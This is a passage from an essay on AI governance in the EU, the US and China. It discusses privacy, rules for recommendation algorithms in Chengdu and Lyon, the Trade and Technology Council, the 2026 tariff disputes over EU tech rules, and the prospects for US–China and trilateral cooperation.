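If they are right, a pluralist might have to accept the Chinese reading of privacy as valid. But their own article gives a reason to doubt them. Japan has a similar Buddhist and Confucian culture, yet they report that Japanese people trust their government less than many Europeans trust theirs. The 2020 study gives further reasons for doubt. When Baidu's co-founder Robin Li said in 2018 that Chinese people would often trade privacy for convenience, there was a fierce backlash on Chinese social media. In one survey, 54% of respondents called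 data breaches a severe problem. These complaints were mainly about companies, so they don't refute the claim about trust in the state. But while people cannot safely criticise the state's use of their data, they have not clearly consented to it, and a survey can't settle the matter.

### A delivery app in Chengdu and Lyon

Suppose one company runs the same app in Chengdu and Lyon. The app recommends restaurants and short videos, sets delivery prices, and sends riders out with the food.

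In Chengdu, a single regulation, China's 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms, covers all of this. According to EuroHub4Sino (2024), a European research project on China, the company must tell users when an algorithm is making recommendations, protect minors, and let users manage the personal data behind the recommendations. It may not charge customers different prices because of their personal characteristics. If its algorithm could influence public opinion, the company must also file information about the algorithm in a state registry. The provisions also give riders some protection from overly demanding workloads.

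In Lyon, several laws apply to the same company. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, requires it to explain the main criteria behind its recommendations. If it has 45 million or more users in the EU, it must also offer them recommendations that aren't based on profiling. Consumer law requires it to disclose when an algorithm has personalised a price, but doesn't generally forbid personalised pricing. A 2024 directive on platform work covers riders, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The AI Act adds few requirements for an ordinary recommender system.

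On paper, a customer in Chengdu has better protection against personalised prices than one in the EU. But the company that provides her feed must also "vigorously disseminate positive energy", a Party phrase for uplifting content. EU law requires the largest platforms to assess their effect on public debate but doesn't require them to promote a particular mood. The Chinese provisions protect her from the company while helping the state shape what she sees, much as one would expect from Fung and Etienne's account of privacy.

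Recommender systems also complicate a well-known contrast between the EU and China. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan (2023), in *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance*, call the EU's approach mainly horizontal, with one general law for most uses of AI, and China's mainly vertical, with separate rules for particular applications. For recommenders this is nearly reversed, because China has one regulation and the EU has a handful. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan do allow for mixtures, noting that the EU pairs the AI Act with laws on data and platforms, and that China reuses its algorithm registry from one regulation to the next.

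Cowls and his co-authors expect a general law to be more predictable for companies. They expect specific laws to fit particular harms better, but at the risk of creating a costly patchwork of rules. They also observe that some Chinese requirements are so vague that regulators can demand almost any change. European companies complain of vagueness too, but they can take a regulator to an independent court.

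### Whether the description of China still fits

China's government still gives innovation a high priority. Its AI Plus policy of August 2025 aims to spread AI through the whole economy, much as the AIDP did with its lists of industries. The description of China's ethical principles as having little to back them up is now less accurate. An interview published by the Stockholm institute ISDP (2026) describes three main bodies: the Cyberspace Administration, which has issued the most consequential rules; the science ministry, which handles ethics; and a standards administration, which writes technical standards. Guidelines from 2023 require certain organisations to set up ethics review committees.

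China has also continued to regulate particular applications of AI instead of passing a general law, and in April 2026 it added rules for human-like AI services. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) interpret this approach as a deliberate strategy of legislating in phases and experimenting along the way. If they are right, the lack of a general law is weak evidence that the government cares little about regulation.

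Other scholars doubt that a single label can describe China's approach to AI governance. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) calls it a hybrid of top-down rules like the EU's and American-style competition between companies and provinces. *State, Society, and Market* (2025) disputes the common view that it is monolithic. Cowls and co-authors describe the AIDP as a wish list, which supports both papers and fits poorly with any one-phrase summary of "China's strategy".

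Cowls and co-authors preferred the EU's approach to that of the US largely because the EU was writing enforceable rules while the US relied on voluntary ones. China had binding rules for recommendation algorithms in 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft, and the EU's duties for high-risk systems still do not apply. If binding rules were enough, China would have been ahead of both. The authors must therefore also value the EU's courts, which can hold the state itself to the rules. They state this condition in their study of China but leave it mostly unstated when they compare the EU with the US.

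## Cooperation between the three powers: what the authors expected and what followed

In 2021, Roberts and colleagues thought deep cooperation between the EU and the US on AI governance was unlikely, though not impossible. Many commentators wanted the two to govern AI together, partly as a counterweight to China, and President Biden had just promised a return to multilateralism.

### Shared principles and deep cooperation

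The authors never define "deep" cooperation, but their examples show roughly what they mean. Both the EU and the US support the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, which call for AI that is human-centred, transparent and accountable, among other things. This cooperation is shallow because the principles are voluntary and each government can interpret them as it likes. Deep cooperation would require the two to agree on what these terms mean in practice and act on that agreement.

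A government may also join an international body without sharing its aims. The US at first refused to join the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative to guide responsible AI development, because it feared that the focus on ethics would hinder innovation. It joined in May 2020, but mainly to counter China, according to the authors.

The AI Partnership for Defense, which the US launched in September 2020, had more substance. Its members share data and lessons and try to make their military systems work together. However, Denmark and France were founding members while Germany and the Netherlands were not, so the US was cooperating with some EU states rather than with the EU itself. The EU had no developed position on military AI.

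### Digital sovereignty and the Brussels effect

The authors are doubtful mainly because both sides export their own approach. The US does so openly, using trade deals and diplomatic pressure to stop other countries from requiring companies to keep data within their borders. The authors call this agenda "digital free trade".

The EU does so less directly, through what the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. The EU's market is so large that foreign companies follow its rules to sell there. Many then apply the same rules worldwide, and other governments copy them. This had already happened with the GDPR. The draft AI Act would likewise cover companies based elsewhere if people in the EU used their systems' output.

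The EU also wants digital sovereignty, meaning that it, rather than foreign companies and states, controls its digital technology, data and rules. *Safeguarding European values with digital sovereignty* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) defines the term more abstractly, as "a form of legitimate, controlling authority" over things like data, software and standards. On this definition, companies can compete with governments for control. For example, during the COVID-19 pandemic, at least 19 member states turned to Apple and Google for the function that alerts people to a risky contact. The companies decided which phones could use it and how long to offer it.

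To find out what EU institutions meant by "digital sovereignty", the group read 180 of their web pages that used the term between March 2020 and March 2021. Emerging technologies came up most often, on 42 pages, followed by infrastructure (34), data governance (33) and cybersecurity (24). Only 13 pages linked digital sovereignty to limiting the power of large platforms.

These counts are hard to reconcile with the EU–US paper, which says that digital sovereignty "largely centres on curtailing American technology companies" and so conflicts directly with digital free trade. If Europe builds its own chips and supercomputers, it will depend less on American suppliers, but they can still sell there. The direct conflict is mostly over rules for data and platforms.

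### The Schrems II ruling

Roberts and colleagues also argue that the EU and the US use the same terms but hold different values. Both call for "human-centred" AI, which includes privacy, but the EU has far stricter data protection law. Their example is the European Court of Justice's July 2020 judgment known as Schrems II, after Max Schrems, an Austrian campaigner who had complained about Facebook sending Europeans' data to the US. The Court struck down Privacy Shield, the framework that many companies relied on for such transfers, because it found that American intelligence agencies had too much access to the data and that Europeans had no adequate legal remedy.

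The ruling is good evidence of a legal difference but weaker evidence that the two governments wanted different things. The judges overruled the EU's own executive, the European Commission, which had negotiated and approved Privacy Shield. They also objected to state surveillance, whereas the authors' complaints about the US mostly concern companies. The case is closer to what the authors say about China, where people have no independent court to turn to if the state misuses their data.

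### Cooperation under Biden

The authors doubted that deep cooperation would come. They expected more friction over American technology companies as the EU pursued digital sovereignty, but thought the EU and the US might work more closely in areas such as defence if relations with China kept getting worse.

The best test of the authors' doubts is the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), which the EU and the US set up in June 2021 to coordinate policy on AI, chips and other technologies. It met six times, from Pittsburgh in September 2021 to Leuven in April 2024. *A stronger partner*, from the European foreign policy think tank ECFR, credits it with "modest but tangible results" on AI and other technologies but says that progress on trade stalled, mostly because the US was unwilling to bargain. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Adaptation or Atrophy* finds few groundbreaking results, though it values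 the regular contact between officials. Both sides wanted the TTC to work, so its modest record supports the authors' doubts.

Eunews (2024) reported that after the Leuven meeting the Commission would not say whether the TTC had a future. *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), a bulletin from the Polish research institute PISM, predicted that the TTC would matter less in Trump's second term.

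Cooperation on data transfers went better than the authors' argument would suggest. In October 2022 Biden ordered limits on what intelligence agencies could do with Europeans' data and created a way for Europeans to complain. The Commission approved the EU–US Data Privacy Framework in July 2023, and the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to it in September 2025. The US changed its practice to meet a European standard, which goes well beyond signing the same principles. It did so because a court had put a valuable flow of data at risk. The protections depend largely on an executive order that a later president can revoke.

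### The disputes over EU digital rules

Friction over technology companies has grown, as the authors forecast. In June 2026, a day after the EU ratified a trade deal, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country that taxes American technology firms' digital services (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). In July, members of Congress urged him to investigate the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

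Two days later the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for using its search engine and app store to steer people towards its own services. Superville and Binkley (2026) report in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* that Trump responded the next day by announcing an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the president to impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices the US finds unreasonable or discriminatory. He predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said that the penalties on American companies would be reversed.

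This forecast was fairly safe, since the Biden administration had already discussed retaliating against digital taxes when the authors wrote. Their explanation, that the disagreement predated Trump's first term and would survive a change of president, is more interesting. The tax dispute did continue under both presidents, but the TTC and the data deal suggest that a president can make a large difference to how well the two sides manage the disagreement.

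The 2026 disputes are also much more about taxes, competition and online platforms than about AI. They confirm what the authors said about technology companies, but are only indirect evidence that different visions of a Good AI Society prevent cooperation. In *The EU and the US*, a blog post about the paper, Roberts and Floridi (2021) expected American companies to lobby heavily against the AI Act, and noted that Facebook had already called many of the Act's requirements unfeasible. The EU has since postponed the duties on high-risk systems, although missing technical standards explain at least part of the delay.

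### China and closer ties in defence

A common threat did bring the EU and the US closer. The think tank CEPA credits the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) with helping them unite against Russia's invasion of Ukraine and then agree on "derisking" from China, which means depending on it less without cutting economic ties.

This fits the authors' forecast only loosely. Much of the pressure came from Russia, and derisking is more an economic policy than a military one. The authors said only that closer engagement was "possible", so hardly any outcome could have proved them wrong. They would have preferred the US to bring the two sides closer by turning its statements about ethical AI into enforceable rules, but Congress has not done this.

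### The US and China

Hine and Floridi (2022) wrote the group's comparison of the US with China, *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, without Cowls. Emmie Hine had also worked on the EU–US paper. They adopted the same ethical pluralism but added word-counting software. They identified the 20 terms most characteristic of each text in a set of 16 American policy documents and four national Chinese ones. The Chinese documents had a more consistent focus, though this is unsurprising because the American ones came from three administrations.

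The software also showed that the American documents mention China more than the Chinese documents mention America. One American report, by a commission on national security, mentioned China 205 times. Only one of the national Chinese documents mentioned America, and it did so eight times. Hine and Floridi find that both countries want to lead the world in AI, so they don't take this difference to mean that China isn't competing.

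Cowls and his co-authors trace the American approach to a Protestant ethic of individual work and success, and the Chinese approach to a Confucian ideal of harmony under a ruler who keeps society stable. They argue that the two visions can be compatible because both traditions aim to benefit "the people". In their view, a country that hoarded the benefits of AI would provoke conflict, which would harm the people of both countries, so cooperation is the only coherent way for either country to achieve its domestic vision. They see room for dialogue, despite serious obstacles such as China's use of AI against Uyghurs and American talk of competition.

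The argument gives both governments a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't show that they will. Hine and Floridi acknowledge that the desire for political power is an obstacle, but reply that AI could bring prosperity to all and make traditional geopolitical influence obsolete. That seems optimistic, because whoever controlled the AI would have a great deal of influence.

### Common ground in official documents

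Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give more detailed grounds for hope in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents by governments, companies and others, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the documents line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two authors then separately judged how far the countries' views on each topic overlapped, and settled disagreements by discussion.

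| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that are hard to interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
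| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot projects |

Some of this supports the sceptics. Privacy, the value Cowls and his co-authors use most often to show that shared words can mislead, is the one risk with weak overlap. Even when both countries name the same danger, they may mean different things. A Chinese state-linked institute tests whether models give out information on hazardous chemicals, but treats this as a problem of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Under Biden's 2023 order on AI, the concern was how much a model would add to an attacker's ability to build a weapon. So the two governments could agree to test for chemical risks but run quite different tests.

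Governments can cooperate against a danger without wanting the same kind of society. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the US and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear safety during the Cold War, and that the US and China have agreed to keep AI from controlling decisions about nuclear weapons. They recommend that the two governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced models from terrorists and other non-state groups. Technical bodies could work on the reliability of commercial products.

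Their evidence quickly became outdated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has revoked. The authors acknowledge this but expect some continuity, including limited talks with China.

### Barriers to an agreement among all three

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) write in *Global AI governance* that an agreement between China, the EU and the US might be enough to reduce the main risks of AI, because so few places have the capacity to develop and regulate it. One of the two kinds of obstacle they describe is geopolitical: there is no world government to enforce an agreement, and states distrust each other more when they think a technology brings military and economic advantage. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said that American export controls on chips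 undermined the prospects for cooperation.

The other obstacle is the poor state of international institutions. They have more members and harder problems than their founders planned for, and their mandates often overlap. Several bodies write AI standards, for instance, so companies can choose the one that suits them. Countries also fail to act on agreements. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but by the spring of 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO on the proposed policy tools.

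Roberts and colleagues therefore reject proposals for a powerful central agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They would rather improve coordination between existing institutions, with the OECD supplying expert analysis for now. They argue that AI covers too many problems for one agency and lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear materials. The point about bottlenecks is doubtful, since the American export controls they describe work by restricting access to advanced chips. An agency that monitored only the largest models might be more practical than one for all of AI.

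They recognise that their own proposal also has a weakness, because China is not a member of the OECD and some states may see the organisation as too European. They suggest that the G20, which includes all three powers, could delegate work to the OECD, but they doubt that it would, partly because China prefers the UN.

### China's 2025 plan

China confirmed that preference on 26 July 2025, when it released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. In *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*, an interview with Hendrix (2025), the Stanford researcher Graham Webster describes the plan as a cooperative pitch centred on the UN and the needs of developing countries. It proposes a global platform for sharing data and gives companies and other non-government groups a role, whereas China has traditionally wanted only governments to decide how to run the internet.

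The plan commits China to nothing specific, and no other government or organisation signed it. Webster also sees self-interest in China's choice of the UN, because China has a veto there. The veto applies only in the Security Council, but China would still have more influence at the UN than in the OECD or any group of Western allies.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had come out three days earlier, with "winning the race" on the cover. Webster finds some common ground between the two plans, such as support for open models, but the American plan seeks an alliance of like-minded countries using American technology. In 2024 Roberts and colleagues had warned that two separate systems of AI governance were forming, one with China and one without; the two plans would push those systems further apart.
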